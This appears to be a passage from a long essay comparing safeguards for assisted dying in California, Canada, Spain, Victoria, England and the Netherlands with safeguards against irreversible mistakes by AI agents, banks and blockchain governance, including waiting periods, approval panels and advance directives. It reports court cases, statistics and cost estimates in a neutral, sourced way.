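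Ryan Spielvogel, a California doctor, explained the change to British legislators in January 2025. He estimated that about 30% of patients died during the original wait, according to the official record, Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2025). He said patients had usually been thinking about assisted dying for weeks before they first asked, and that he and his colleagues almost never saw a decision change between the two requests. He gave no number for patients who lost capacity or withdrew.

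After the change, deaths from drugs prescribed under the law rose from 486 in 2021 to 853 in 2022, according to California's health department. Some of the increase probably came from patients who would previously have died waiting, but growing awareness of the law could also have contributed. The totals can't show whether any of the additional patients would have changed their minds in the two weeks they no longer had to wait.

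### Wishes that rise and fall

Older studies of dying patients make Spielvogel's testimony surprising. The Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues reported in 1995 that 17 of 200 terminally ill patients had a serious and persistent desire to die. Two weeks later, they could interview only six of the 17 again, and the desire had weakened in four. In 1999 his group published a larger study in which 168 cancer patients rated their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Ratings usually changed by less than 10 points, but patients' largest swings averaged 33 points within 12 hours and 68 points within a month. Depression, anxiety and shortness of breath were among the main influences.

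Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues asked directly about assisted dying in a survey of terminally ill patients published in 2000. When they surveyed the patients again a few months later, half of those who had been considering it for themselves no longer were, and almost as many others had started to.

These results contradict Spielvogel less than they seem to. Rating one's will to live, or considering assisted dying, is very different from asking a doctor for it. People who make a formal request have usually had their doubts already, and many with passing wishes never make one. Canada's low withdrawal rate supports this. Yet formal requests aren't perfectly stable. One patient told Oczkowski and colleagues that the weeks of deciding went "up and down like an elevator." In 2020, 51 Canadians withdrew immediately before the procedure, about one for every 145 who went through with it.

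How long a wait should be depends on how quickly wishes change. Suppose a patient wants to die on 70% of days, and each day is independent of the last. If asked on two different days, the patient has a 0.7², or 49%, chance of saying yes both times. Asking on four days lowers the chance of four yeses to 24%, while a patient whose wish never changes would still say yes every time. If wishes change this fast, asking more often is better than waiting longer, and California's 48 hours might be enough. But a depressive episode can last for months, so someone who asks to die at the beginning of one may give the same answer 48 hours later, and quite possibly after 15 days.

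### Why completed waits prove little

Everyone who completes a waiting period still wants to die at the end of it, because those who changed their minds have dropped out. A 100% yes rate at the second request therefore can't show whether the wait protected anyone.

Withdrawals don't show how long the wait should be either. A wait protects someone only if they change their mind during it and would otherwise have died before doing so. Some of the 232 Canadians who withdrew in 2020 would have waited at least as long for a clinician even without a required waiting period. Others changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the passage of time. Health Canada's report quotes a practitioner whose patient lived alone and had been exhausted at home. The patient entered a palliative care unit to have his request assessed, received proper pain relief and canceled within hours. He needed care, and a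 ten-day wait at home might not have helped.

The rule might have protected anywhere from none to nearly all of those 232 people. It is also impossible to know what the 1,193 who died first would have decided. Spielvogel's observation is limited in the same way, because about 30% of patients never reached the second request, but it is still evidence that few of those who did changed their minds.

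A better test would compare similar patients with different waits, but even that could only count deaths, and couldn't identify the ones patients would have regretted. On the available evidence, a fixed wait is hard to justify for patients in their last weeks, because few withdraw their requests, many die before the wait ends, and asking again just before the act catches some changes of mind without delaying anyone. A wait is easier to justify for people who are not dying, provided that someone uses the time to find and try other kinds of help.

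### When a wait helps with computer actions

If an agent repeats a request after a waiting period, that is even weaker evidence for the request than it would be from a patient. A model that rereads the same records a week later will probably make the same mistake, such as confusing two shops. Waiting helps only if new information arrives or another person reviews the request, and only while someone can still stop or reverse the action.

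British banks have had a rule of this kind since October 2024. If they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, they may hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. The money stays at the customer's own bank during the hold, so the payment is easy to cancel. The rule covers only suspicious payments, so most customers never have to wait.

Whether the delay works depends on who has been deceived. If a thief has stolen a password, the real customer will object as soon as the bank contacts her, as long as it uses a phone number the thief hasn't changed. But many fraudsters persuade customers to send the money themselves. A caller posing as the bank's security team may tell a customer to move her savings to a "safe account" and warn her not to trust anyone who asks about it. She won't object even after 72 hours, so the bank has to use the time to question her story and investigate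 the receiving account.

Someone who can stop the action must also be at work during the waiting period. In February 2016, thieves sent payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank just before the country's weekend, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The central bank's requests to stop the money arrived during a public holiday there, when most of it was still in the accounts. The thieves withdrew it after the Philippine bank reopened. For several days, nobody with the power to stop them was both informed and on duty.

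### Time locks and the Beanstalk theft

Blockchain projects often manage large sums through programs that nobody can override. Holders of a project's tokens vote on changes. A time lock then prevents an approved change from running for a fixed period, during which anyone can inspect the code.

Compound, a lending service, has a two-day lock. In July 2024 a group of large holders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million in tokens into a fund the group ran. Other holders protested, and the group agreed to cancel the transfer. The lock gave opponents time to negotiate after they knew the result but before the money moved.

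Three years earlier, the same kind of procedure had failed Compound in two ways. Voters approved an update with a bug that paid some users far too many tokens, and nobody noticed the error in time, even though the code was public throughout the vote and the lock. The repair then had to go through the same procedure, which took about a week, while tens of millions of dollars in tokens remained exposed. A wait that covers every change also delays emergency repairs. Compound would have lost less if someone had been able to pause payments immediately, a much safer power than the power to send them.

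Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, had an emergency rule that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after someone submitted it. On April 16, 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds and another to donate money to Ukraine. The next day, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in assets through a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. In that transaction, the attacker used the borrowed assets to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, emptied the funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

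The proposal had been public for a day, and nobody stopped it. Closer attention might have helped, but the waiting period also came too early. The proposal had almost no support that day, so it was easy to ignore, and once it had the votes, there was no time left to object. With a delay between the vote and the transfer, people would have seen that a theft had been approved, and someone with the power to cancel it could have acted. If voters had also been required to keep their tokens throughout the delay, a flash loan would have been useless.

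A company should likewise start an agent's waiting period after approval, when the exact action is settled. If the agent can switch to deleting a different account on the last day of a one-week wait, reviewers will have spent the week checking the wrong deletion.

### A seven-day hold at the hosting company

With an automated reviewer and an employee checking every request, about two of the hosting company's 20 monthly mistakes still get through. Suppose the company holds every approved deletion for seven days and can restore the account during that week. If half of the affected customers complain in time, about one wrong deletion remains, but 980 customers with valid requests each wait a week.

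That is 980 customer-weeks of delay to save one account, but most customers who close an account have already left and won't notice. If storage and inconvenience cost an average of 50 cents per customer, an assumed figure, the hold costs $490 a month, which is cheap if it saves a working shop with years of orders.

Each additional week of a hold helps less than the one before. In the next table, half of the customers who haven't yet noticed are assumed to notice each week.

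| Length of hold | Wrong deletions left | Accounts saved by the last week | Customer-weeks per account saved by that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | | |
| 1 week | 1.0 | 1.0 | 980 |
| 2 weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,960 |
| 3 weeks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3,920 |

The assumption probably overstates the value of the later weeks, because customers who check their sites daily complain first. The owner of a shop that sells only Christmas decorations may not check theirs until autumn.

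The share of customers who complain also depends on whether the website stays up during the hold. If it does, they have nothing to notice. System administrators sometimes run a "scream test", switching a service off before removing it and waiting to see who protests. If the company did the same, a customer who missed its email might still notice that their shop had stopped taking orders.

The company can avoid most of the delay by applying the hold only to accounts in use. On the earlier figures, 400 requests a month involve these accounts, and 382 of those are valid. If the two remaining mistakes are distributed like the original 20, about 1.8 of them involve accounts in use. The hold would then save 0.9 accounts instead of one and delay 382 customers instead of 980.

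Some customers will have good reason to want their site erased immediately, such as a person whose stalker has found private photos on it. Oregon can exempt dying patients from its waiting period fairly safely because a doctor confirms that death is near. Anyone can claim urgency to a hosting company, including an intruder, so an employee should waive the hold only after confirming the owner's identity through another channel. Taking the site offline at once would meet many urgent requests without deleting anything.

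The company must also decide what happens if an account's owner doesn't respond during the waiting period. In assisted dying, nothing happens when the period ends unless the patient asks again or confirms, whereas after a bank's hold or a time lock, the action usually goes ahead unless someone objects. The hosting company could follow the medical rule and delete an account only if its owner confirms on the seventh day, which would protect an owner who never saw the warning. But if 10% of the 382 customers with valid requests forgot to confirm, the company would keep about 38 unwanted accounts a month. It could send those customers a reminder, but nobody can restore a shop deleted by mistake once the backups are gone.

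## Requiring permission from a panel beforehand

A Dutch doctor may carry out euthanasia against a consultant's advice, but a doctor in Spain must first get approval from a regional commission. Such a panel can stop a mistake while the patient is still alive, but every patient has to wait for its decision, including those whose cases raise no doubt.

### How a Spanish commission decides

Each region has its own commission of at least seven members, who must include doctors, nurses and lawyers. The Basque commission belongs to the regional health department but is outside its chain of command, according to the Comisión de Garantía y Evaluación de Euskadi's *Informe CGyEE 2025*.

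The patient makes two written requests, normally at least 15 days apart. If the first doctor approves, an independent consultant has ten days to report. The first doctor then has three working days to send the file to the commission. The commission's chair picks two members, a doctor and a lawyer, to judge it. They read the medical records and may interview the patient and the clinicians. If the two disagree, the full commission decides. The legal deadlines allow about two weeks for the commission's part and 30 to 40 days from first request to decision, according to the *2024 Annual Report on the Provision of Aid in Dying* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Health.

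A patient refused by either doctor or by the pair of commission members can appeal to the commission. It must answer within 20 days, and if the pair made the refusal, they take no part in the appeal. A patient who loses can go to court. In 2024 patients brought 75 appeals and won 20. A Spanish commission can therefore correct wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, while the Dutch committees never see requests that a doctor turned down.

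### What the commissions refused

Of the 929 Spanish requests that ended in 2024, 426 (46%) led to an assisted death and 141 (15%) to a final refusal. Another 54 patients withdrew, and 308 (33%) died before they could receive euthanasia. The ministry also reports at what stage doctors or commissions refused requests and at what stage patients died.

| Stage | Cases decided | Refused | Died waiting for this decision |
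|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 776 | 96 (12.4%) | 115 |
| Consultant | 609 | 40 (6.6%) | 65 |
| Commission | 529 | 21 (4.0%) | 45 |

The remaining 83 patients died after the commission had approved their requests, 19 of them after asking for a postponement. The refusals in the table total more than 141 because they include some that patients successfully appealed.

The refusal rate falls at each stage, either because the two doctors have already removed most unsuitable cases or because commission members defer to colleagues who have met the patient. As with the Dutch consultants' high approval rate, the percentages don't show which explanation is right.

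The commissions refused 21 requests in 2024, so they prevented at most 21 wrongful deaths. Patients waited an average of 15 days (the median was ten) between the consultant's report and the commission's decision. Across 529 cases, that adds up to about 8,100 days, or 385 for each refusal. Forty-five patients died at this stage, about two for every refusal. Some of them would have died without euthanasia even if no commission had reviewed their case, because patients typically took another 15 days after approval to arrange it. A wrongful assisted death is also arguably much worse than a death from illness during the wait. Doctors may also prepare a case more carefully when they know that a commission will read it, a possible benefit that these figures leave out.

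Faster commissions might not greatly reduce the number of patients who die during the process. In Navarre, the median time from first request to decision was 27 days, and 30% of applicants died before receiving euthanasia. In Andalusia, the median was 62 days, and 28% died. Navarre had only 23 cases, so chance could explain much of this, but when patients apply probably matters as much as how quickly the commission works. Across Spain, half of those who died during the process did so within 27 days of their first request, before even a procedure that ran on time would normally have finished.

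Provisional figures for 2025 look similar. *Evaluación* (2026), by Derecho a Morir Dignamente, a Spanish group that campaigns for euthanasia, reports 1,187 completed requests and 565 assisted deaths, using health ministry data. Another 374 patients died during the process, most of them before the commission decided. First doctors refused 135 requests, consultants refused 29, and the commissions' pairs refused 13. Of 68 appeals, 18 succeeded. Derecho a Morir Dignamente complains of a "bureaucratic labyrinth" and missed deadlines, but by these figures patients' own doctors refuse far more of them than the commissions do.

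### A father's objection in Catalonia

Noelia Castillo, a young woman with paraplegia, received the Catalan commission's approval for euthanasia on 18 July 2024, according to Notife's *Quién es Noelia Castillo Ramos, la joven parapléjica que recibirá la eutanasia*. Her father went to court to stop it, with lawyers from Abogados Cristianos, a conservative Catholic group. He argued that her psychiatric history cast doubt on her capacity and said she had changed her mind. A court filing published by Maldita.es (2026), a Spanish fact-checking organization, cites a handwritten request to postpone the euthanasia.

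The first court ruled against the father. Ara's *Court rejects father's request to stop daughter's euthanasia* reports that every doctor who had treated the daughter considered her capable, and that her father offered no evidence to the contrary. She had not lived with either parent since the authorities removed her from their custody as a child.

Catalonia's high court also upheld the approval, but confirmed that the father had the right to bring the case. According to Ara's *Noelia's euthanasia is postponed again*, the judges held that parents may challenge an approval if they think the commission ignored basic legal requirements, though they may still lose. A lower court in Barcelona had earlier refused to hear a case brought by a different father, who objected to his son's euthanasia. Spain's Supreme Court also found the procedure lawful. Castillo died by euthanasia on 26 March 2026.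 Ara's *With Noelia's euthanasia, they have tried to change in the courts* (2026) puts her wait at 20 months.

Spanish law sets a deadline for almost every step up to the commission's decision, but not for the litigation that followed. Castillo's father lost every appeal and still delayed her death far longer than the commission had taken to approve it. There is a good argument for pausing while a court considers a serious objection, because no later ruling can reverse a death. That argument is weaker when the objection is that Castillo had changed her mind. A Spanish patient can cancel or postpone at any time, so the simplest way to test that claim was to ask her. Asking her was a less reliable way to settle whether she had capacity, since a person who lacks it may also insist that she has it.

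A hosting company faces the same problem when one business partner asks it to delete their online shop and the other partner objects. The second partner should be able to stop the deletion, at least briefly, because the data may be theirs too. To prevent anyone with a grudge from blocking a deletion indefinitely, the company could require objectors to say what right they have to the account and which check went wrong. It could also promise a decision within, say, ten days, and keep the data longer only if a court orders it to.

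### Victoria's permits

In Victoria, the state's health department gives permission. After the patient's final request, the doctor sends the department the forms and applies for a permit to prescribe the drugs. Officials have three working days to decide, and they don't meet the patient. In the first year, to June 2020, the department issued 231 permits, and 124 people died after receiving the drugs.

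A permit office can find a missing signature or an assessment by an untrained doctor. It is unlikely to discover that a patient's son was in the room unless someone wrote it down. This matters because so few doctors do the work. According to the Nuffield Trust, ten doctors coordinated or consulted on 55% of Victorian cases in 2023/24. Officials who read every file could notice that the same two doctors always agree, but only by comparing cases, because each file might seem in order.

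### From a judge to a panel in England and Wales

The assisted-dying bill that Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced for England and Wales in October 2024 required a High Court judge to approve each case after two doctors had done so. Critics doubted that the court had enough judges available. MPs later replaced the judge with a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker, The Independent reported. The House of Commons passed the amended bill by 314 votes to 291, according to the BBC's *MPs back assisted dying bill in historic Commons vote*, but the parliamentary session ended before it became law.

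Supporters presented the panel as a stronger safeguard than a judge, who has no special training in recognizing depression or family pressure. *Parliament can deliver safe, fair and compassionate assisted dying law*, a statement by the campaign group Dignity in Dying, argues that having specialist panels oversee every application would ensure rigorous scrutiny and protect vulnerable people. In *Response on the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, Labour MP Fleur Anderson says the panel included a psychiatrist and a social worker to assess capacity and the risk of coercion. She still voted against the bill, partly because the Royal College of Psychiatrists opposed it over the protection of people with mental health problems.

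The government was neutral on the bill but estimated its cost. The Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessment, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (April 2026), estimates that a panel would cost £2,000 a day in fees. It assumes that a panel would hear two cases a day, as tribunals for psychiatric patients do, so each case would cost £1,000. Panels would cost an average of £0.9 million to £3.6 million a year, and the commissioner in charge of them would cost another £10 million a year. These figures exclude setup costs and the cost of administering the panels.

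The department's central estimate was that 2,757 cases would reach a panel by the tenth year. Hearing them would take the equivalent of 19 full-time professionals, about six from each profession. Since members would sit only about 15 days a year, the panels would need a pool of 273 people. Having one judge hear each case at the same speed would have taken a third of the professional time, so the switch to panels eased the pressure on the High Court but used more people overall.

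Panels could also refuse cases, and the department had little evidence for predicting how often they would. It assumed that 75% of applicants would reach the panel and 60% would have an assisted death, with withdrawals, deaths from illness and panel refusals together accounting for the difference. A rejected applicant could ask the commissioner to send the case to a second panel, but only on grounds of legal error, irrationality or unfair procedure. The bill gave relatives who opposed an approval no equivalent way to challenge it.

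Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, introduced a new version on 17 June 2026, according to the government's page on the *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026). *Revised assisted dying estimates show bill is not fit for purpose* (Pollock, 2026), an opinion piece against the bill, reports that in August the government raised its forecast of assisted deaths in the tenth year from 2,183 to 3,502. If the number of cases needing review rose in proportion, a panel system would have to handle about 4,400 a year. The Commons rejected the bill on 11 September (Euronews, *UK lawmakers reject assisted dying bill for England and Wales*, 2026). MPs were voting on assisted dying as a whole, so we can infer little from the result about their views on panels.

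| | Spain | Victoria | England and Wales, 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | A doctor and a lawyer; the full commission if they disagree | Health department officials | A senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker |
| Contact with the patient | Optional | None | Normally questions the patient |
| Time for the decision | Median of ten days in 2024 | Three working days | About half a day of hearing, plus the wait for a date |

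### When prior review is worth the delay

Only prior review can prevent an irreversible mistake that the doctors have missed. A committee that reads the file after the death can punish the doctor or improve later cases, but it can't help the patient. Prior review could therefore save some patients, but how many depends on whether the panel can see what the doctors overlooked.

A panel that reads only the doctors' reports depends on their account of the patient. If the doctors overlooked depression, the reports will probably describe a calm and determined person, and a third reader will find nothing wrong. The English panel looks better than the Victorian permit in this respect because its members, including a psychiatrist, would normally hear from the patient. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the three per case. A cheap panel tends to see mostly paperwork, and one that makes its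 own inquiries needs specialists and takes time that dying patients may not have.

A panel may also make earlier reviewers less careful. A consultant who expects a commission to check everything might approve a case despite having doubts, while the commission assumes the consultant had none. It would help if each reviewer recorded their doubts separately, as with any second review.

### Change-approval boards

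Software companies used approval panels long before AI agents existed. In many large firms, a change-approval board of managers and specialists met about once a week to decide which changes could go into live systems. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim studied these boards for DORA, a research program on how companies develop and release software, and reported the results in *Accelerate* (2018). They drew on about 23,000 survey responses collected over four years.

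Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes less often, took longer to put each change into use and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. The researchers concluded that outside approval was worse than no approval process at all, and recommended review by a colleague on the same team, supported by automated tests. But requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not clearly associated with performance.

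DORA's 2019 report similarly found that organizations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and it again found no sign that these processes reduced failures. In 2023 DORA reported that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, which supports the point about speed but doesn't test approval boards. All of these findings come from one research program that relies on people's descriptions of their own teams, so they don't independently confirm one another.

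The surveys also can't show that boards cause slow releases. A bank with fragile old systems might set up a board because its changes are dangerous, and release slowly for the same reason. Failure rates count how many changes go wrong but not how much damage they do, so a board that prevented one disaster every five years would hardly affect them. Engineers could also have reversed most of these changes. The research is good evidence against sending every routine change to a board, but much weaker evidence on whether a board should review an agent's proposal to erase the only copy of something.

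### Three people for half an hour

Suppose three employees at the hosting company judge each deletion request together for 30 minutes. Judging all 1,000 monthly requests would take 1,000 × 0.5 × 3 = 1,500 hours, or more than nine full-time jobs at 160 hours a month.

| Requests sent to the panel each month | Hours of work | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1,500 | 9.4 |
| The 400 about accounts in use | 600 | 3.8 |
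| The 20 largest accounts | 30 | 0.2 |
| Four exceptional actions | 6 | 0.04 |

The panel's value depends on how many mistakes remain when cases reach it. Let *p* be the chance that a case reaching the panel is mistaken, *s* the share of those mistakes that the panel catches, and *H* the harm from one mistake, in dollars. Each case takes 1.5 hours of staff time, which costs $75 at an assumed $50 an hour, so the panel pays for itself only if *p* × *s* × *H* is more than $75.

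After checks by the automated reviewer and an employee, about 384 requests about accounts in use remain each month, of which 1.8 are mistaken. If the panel catches half of these mistakes, it saves 0.9 accounts a month at about $32,000 each. On the earlier assumptions, a seven-day hold saves the same number for about $210 each, so the panel would be worth its cost for very few small shops.

The result is different if the agent proposes to wipe a storage system that holds the backups of 40,000 customers. Suppose that one in 200 such proposals is mistaken, that the panel again catches half of the mistakes, and that each mistake costs the company and its customers $10 million. Each review then costs $75 and prevents $25,000 of expected harm. Even if the panel spent a week on each proposal, the review would cost much less than the expected harm it prevents.

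A panel therefore makes sense for actions that are rare, can wait, and could do more harm than any single employee should be able to approve. Besides mass deletion, these might include handing a large set of customer records to another company or making an unusually large payment to a new recipient. A hold is of little use for the records, because customers may never find out that their records have left. Urgent actions, such as cutting off an intruder, should not wait for a panel.

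The members should also check different things. For the storage system, an engineer could check what is on it, a customer manager could find out who still needs the data, and a lawyer could check which records the company has to keep. The company would have to choose a voting rule. If each member independently caught half of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 5% of sound proposals, a majority vote would stop 50% of the mistakes and 0.7% of the sound proposals. Letting any member block a proposal would stop 87.5% of the mistakes and 14% of the sound proposals. For an action this destructive, a single objection should at least pause it until all three members have discussed it, much as a disagreement between the Spanish pair sends the case to the full commission.

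The panel's time may be best spent on proposals for standing permissions, such as letting AI agents carry out a type of deletion without approval. Three people could spend a whole day reviewing one proposal and a sample of past cases, using only 24 hours of staff time.

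## Acting on instructions given in advance

An advance directive is a written request that a person makes while they have capacity, for use after they lose it. In the Netherlands it can replace the spoken request for euthanasia, and the other due care criteria then apply as far as the patient's condition allows. A standing permission for an AI agent is similar. In both cases, a person approves an action before knowing the circumstances in which it will take place, and whoever acts on the approval later has to decide what it covers and whether the person would still want the action.

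### A euthanasia in The Hague

In October 2012, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in a Dutch woman whose mother had spent 12 years in a nursing home. Around the same time, she signed a directive with a clause about dementia, which she later revised. Buijsen (2022) quotes both versions in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. In the original, she wanted euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015, she changed this to "when I consider the time right" and ended the clause by stating that euthanasia should take place "at my request". In both versions, she wrote that she did not want to live in a home for people with dementia. Her family doctor considered her capable each time.

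Her condition worsened during 2015. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive*, a summary of the ruling that followed, reports that in those months she often said at home that she wanted to die, and later she would add, "But not now." She told her family doctor that euthanasia was going too far. When the doctor mentioned that she might have to move to a nursing home, she replied, "All right, maybe then."

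At the intake interview for a nursing home, seven weeks before the woman's death, her husband asked the home's doctor to perform euthanasia on the basis of her directive. By then she no longer understood the word "euthanasia". *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) quotes a court's description of her life in the home. She roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. But when dying came up in conversation, she said several times that things were not that bad yet, and one doctor who saw her found her cheerful. The nursing home doctor observed her for long periods, spoke to her family and her former doctors, and consulted two SCEN doctors, who both concluded that the case met the criteria.

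In April 2016, when the woman was 74, the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The family knew. The doctor thought the woman would probably refuse the sedative if asked. The sedative did not work well enough, so the doctor injected more. The woman pulled back when the doctor inserted a drip, and she sat up when the doctor started to inject the lethal drugs. Her family held her while the doctor quickly gave her the rest. The doctor later said that she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said she did not want euthanasia, because in the woman's condition such a statement no longer meant anything.

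### Five bodies and their reasons

| Body | Did the directive justify euthanasia? | Did the doctor carry it out properly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review committee | No | No | Breach |
| Regional disciplinary board | No | No | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | No | Partly | Warning |
| District court, September 2019 | Yes | Yes | No criminal liability |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | The district court could say yes | The district court could say yes | Acquittal stands, warning annulled |

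The review committee accepted that the doctor could reasonably consider the suffering unbearable, but it objected to the request because the revised clause was ambiguous. The clause could mean that the woman wanted euthanasia once she had to live in a nursing home, or only that she planned to ask for it herself while she still could. Because death is irreversible, the committee held that the doctor should have followed the more restrictive reading. It also faulted the hidden sedative, which took away the woman's chance to resist, and held that the doctor should have stopped to think when she sat up. The committee thought that a patient who cannot decide about euthanasia may still be able to decide whether she wants a needle in her arm.

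The health inspectorate then took the doctor to the regional disciplinary board, which held that a directive must be unambiguous. The board thought it was too late to establish what the woman's movement had meant. But it criticized the doctor for not trying to discuss her plan with the patient, which doctors must do even before compulsory treatment. On appeal, the central board agreed that the directive had to be unambiguous and that the doctor should have tried to discuss her plan. It reduced the reprimand to a warning, the lightest sanction, because the doctor had investigated so thoroughly and been open about what she did. It accepted the use of sedation, and it concluded that the doctor did not have to stop when the woman sat up, because she might have been startled or her body might have reacted to the injection.

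The criminal case was the first against a doctor for euthanasia since the law took effect in 2002. Prosecutors charged the doctor with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, but asked the court not to punish her. They argued that she should have checked the woman's wishes for as long as the woman could say anything coherent about living or dying. The District Court of The Hague disagreed. It reasoned that if the woman had wanted euthanasia only at a moment of her own choosing, the directive would have been only notice of a later request, with no effect of its own. The court held that the law did not require the doctor to confirm the wish with a patient who could no longer understand the question.

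The procurator general, an independent official at the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, brought both cases before that court to clarify the law. Such an appeal has no legal consequences for the people involved, according to the court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019). On 21 April 2020 the court found no error in the district court's decision in the criminal case. It annulled the warning in the disciplinary case because the central board should have formed its own opinion instead of starting from the review committee's, and because the board had wrongly assumed that nobody may interpret an unclear directive.

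The district court's point about a directive with no effect of its own is not very strong. People sometimes write down what they intend to ask for later, and the woman had added the words about her own choice herself. Buijsen remarks that her reason for doing so remains a mystery. Her conversations are better evidence for the court's conclusion. In the year before her death, she told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to enter a nursing home.

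### The Supreme Court's tests and the new code

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) explains in the summary of its criminal judgment when a doctor may follow a directive from a patient with advanced dementia.

- **Wording.** The directive must specifically ask for euthanasia in a state where advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing their will.
- **Interpretation.** The doctor may look beyond the literal words to other evidence of what the patient meant.
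- **Contrary signs.** Euthanasia cannot go ahead if the patient's words or behavior show that their present state is not the one the directive describes.
- **Suffering.** The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement.
- **Consultation.** There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one.
- **Sedation.** The doctor must allow for irrational or unpredictable behavior, which can be a reason to give medication beforehand.

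Patients who still have capacity withdraw their advance directive by objecting to euthanasia. After they lose capacity, an objection no longer withdraws the directive, but it can still stop the euthanasia by showing that the patient is not suffering unbearably or is not in the state the directive describes. A doctor may therefore treat such a patient's "I don't want to die" as information about the patient's condition. Asscher and van de Vathorst conclude in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that patients who appear content cannot qualify.

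The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees (RTE) changed their code in November 2020. *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018 naar aanleiding van de arresten van de Hoge Raad*, which contains the new text, sets no expiry date for directives but warns that doubts about a directive grow as it ages. A directive carries more weight if the patient has updated it or confirmed it aloud, and if it describes concrete circumstances in the patient's own words. Doctors do not have to ask patients who can no longer express their will whether they still want to die. If meaningful communication is impossible, doctors also do not have to discuss when and how the euthanasia will happen. One of the two independent doctors should normally be an expert, such as a geriatrician.

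The RTE's chair said the changes meant doctors could be less afraid of the courts and the committees, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020). In the lower house of parliament, the SGP, a conservative Protestant party, objected that the committees had widened the rules without any political decision. The responsible ministers had already rejected the idea that the rulings created a new standard, describing them in a letter to parliament as a confirmation of existing practice (Dutch government, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, 2020). They were right about the principle, since the 2002 law already allowed euthanasia based on a directive. But the committee in the 2016 case had required a clear text and an attempt to interpret the woman's resistance, and the new code requires less on both points.

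The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Judgment 2020-118* (2020) applied the Supreme Court's tests to a woman whose directive was vague. She had asked for euthanasia if she suffered without hope or could not return to a dignified life, but had not said what she meant by dignity. About sixteen months before her death she moved to a new family doctor, who asked her to explain. She said she did not want to live in a nursing home, depend completely on others or stop recognizing her children. Later she no longer recognized them, needed help with everything and was close to needing a nursing home. One consultant advised against euthanasia because he thought there was still a reasonable alternative, and another disagreed. The committee accepted the doctor's decision. This doctor had heard the patient's explanation herself, whereas the doctor in The Hague met her patient only after the patient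 had lost capacity.

### The earlier self and the present one

By the time the courts decided what Dutch doctors may do, philosophers had been arguing for decades about whether a person's earlier wishes should outweigh their present interests.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following a person's earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still capable, had signed a document saying that if she developed dementia, she should not be treated for any other life-threatening illness, or even that she should be killed.

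Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as the pleasure of listening to music. Critical interests concern what people think makes their life as a whole a good one, such as raising children well or remaining independent. Dworkin held that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so he concluded that the last view she formed keeps its authority. He conceded that there might be other good reasons not to kill someone who plainly enjoys her life, but he insisted that keeping Margo alive would violate her autonomy.

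In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the American law professor Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their life a coherent story, since many take each day as it comes and adapt. People who sign directives may also know little about living with dementia. Capable patients can change their minds when an illness turns out to be more bearable than they feared, but Margo has no way to correct such a mistake. Dresser therefore gave priority to the patient's current interests.

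Some evidence supports Dresser's doubts about people's foresight. *Opinions about euthanasia and advanced dementia* (Kouwenhoven, Raijmakers and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which people with Alzheimer's disease tended to rate their quality of life highly, although most outsiders would consider their daily lives undesirable. This does not refute Dworkin, who accepted that Margo was happy. Someone could foresee that happiness accurately and still consider it the wrong ending to their life. But the evidence does count against directives that people wrote only because they feared being miserable.

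Dutch law requires a patient's earlier wishes and present interests to agree, so a doctor could not perform euthanasia on Margo. Asscher and van de Vathorst think this gives too little weight to the directive. They argue that following one would be morally right even when the patient is not noticeably suffering, because the patient had the chance to consider and reject that situation when writing it. De Bontridder and Mijnssen (2020), in *Euthanasie is juist niet het doden van een weerloze patiënt*, likewise argue that a deeply demented patient's wish to live should not guide the doctor.

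Hughes (2020), in *Advance euthanasia directives and the Dutch prosecution*, finds the first of these arguments remarkably weak. Asscher and van de Vathorst write that the directive's author "would have (or should have)" considered being happy with dementia, but Hughes points out that many people who write directives may not have. He also asks whether dementia can destroy so much memory and personality that the patient is literally a different person, in which case the directive would let one person decide on the death of another. The Dutch rulings do not settle this question. They treated the woman in The Hague as the same person throughout, but another patient might have lost more memory and personality than she had.

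### Should conversations count?

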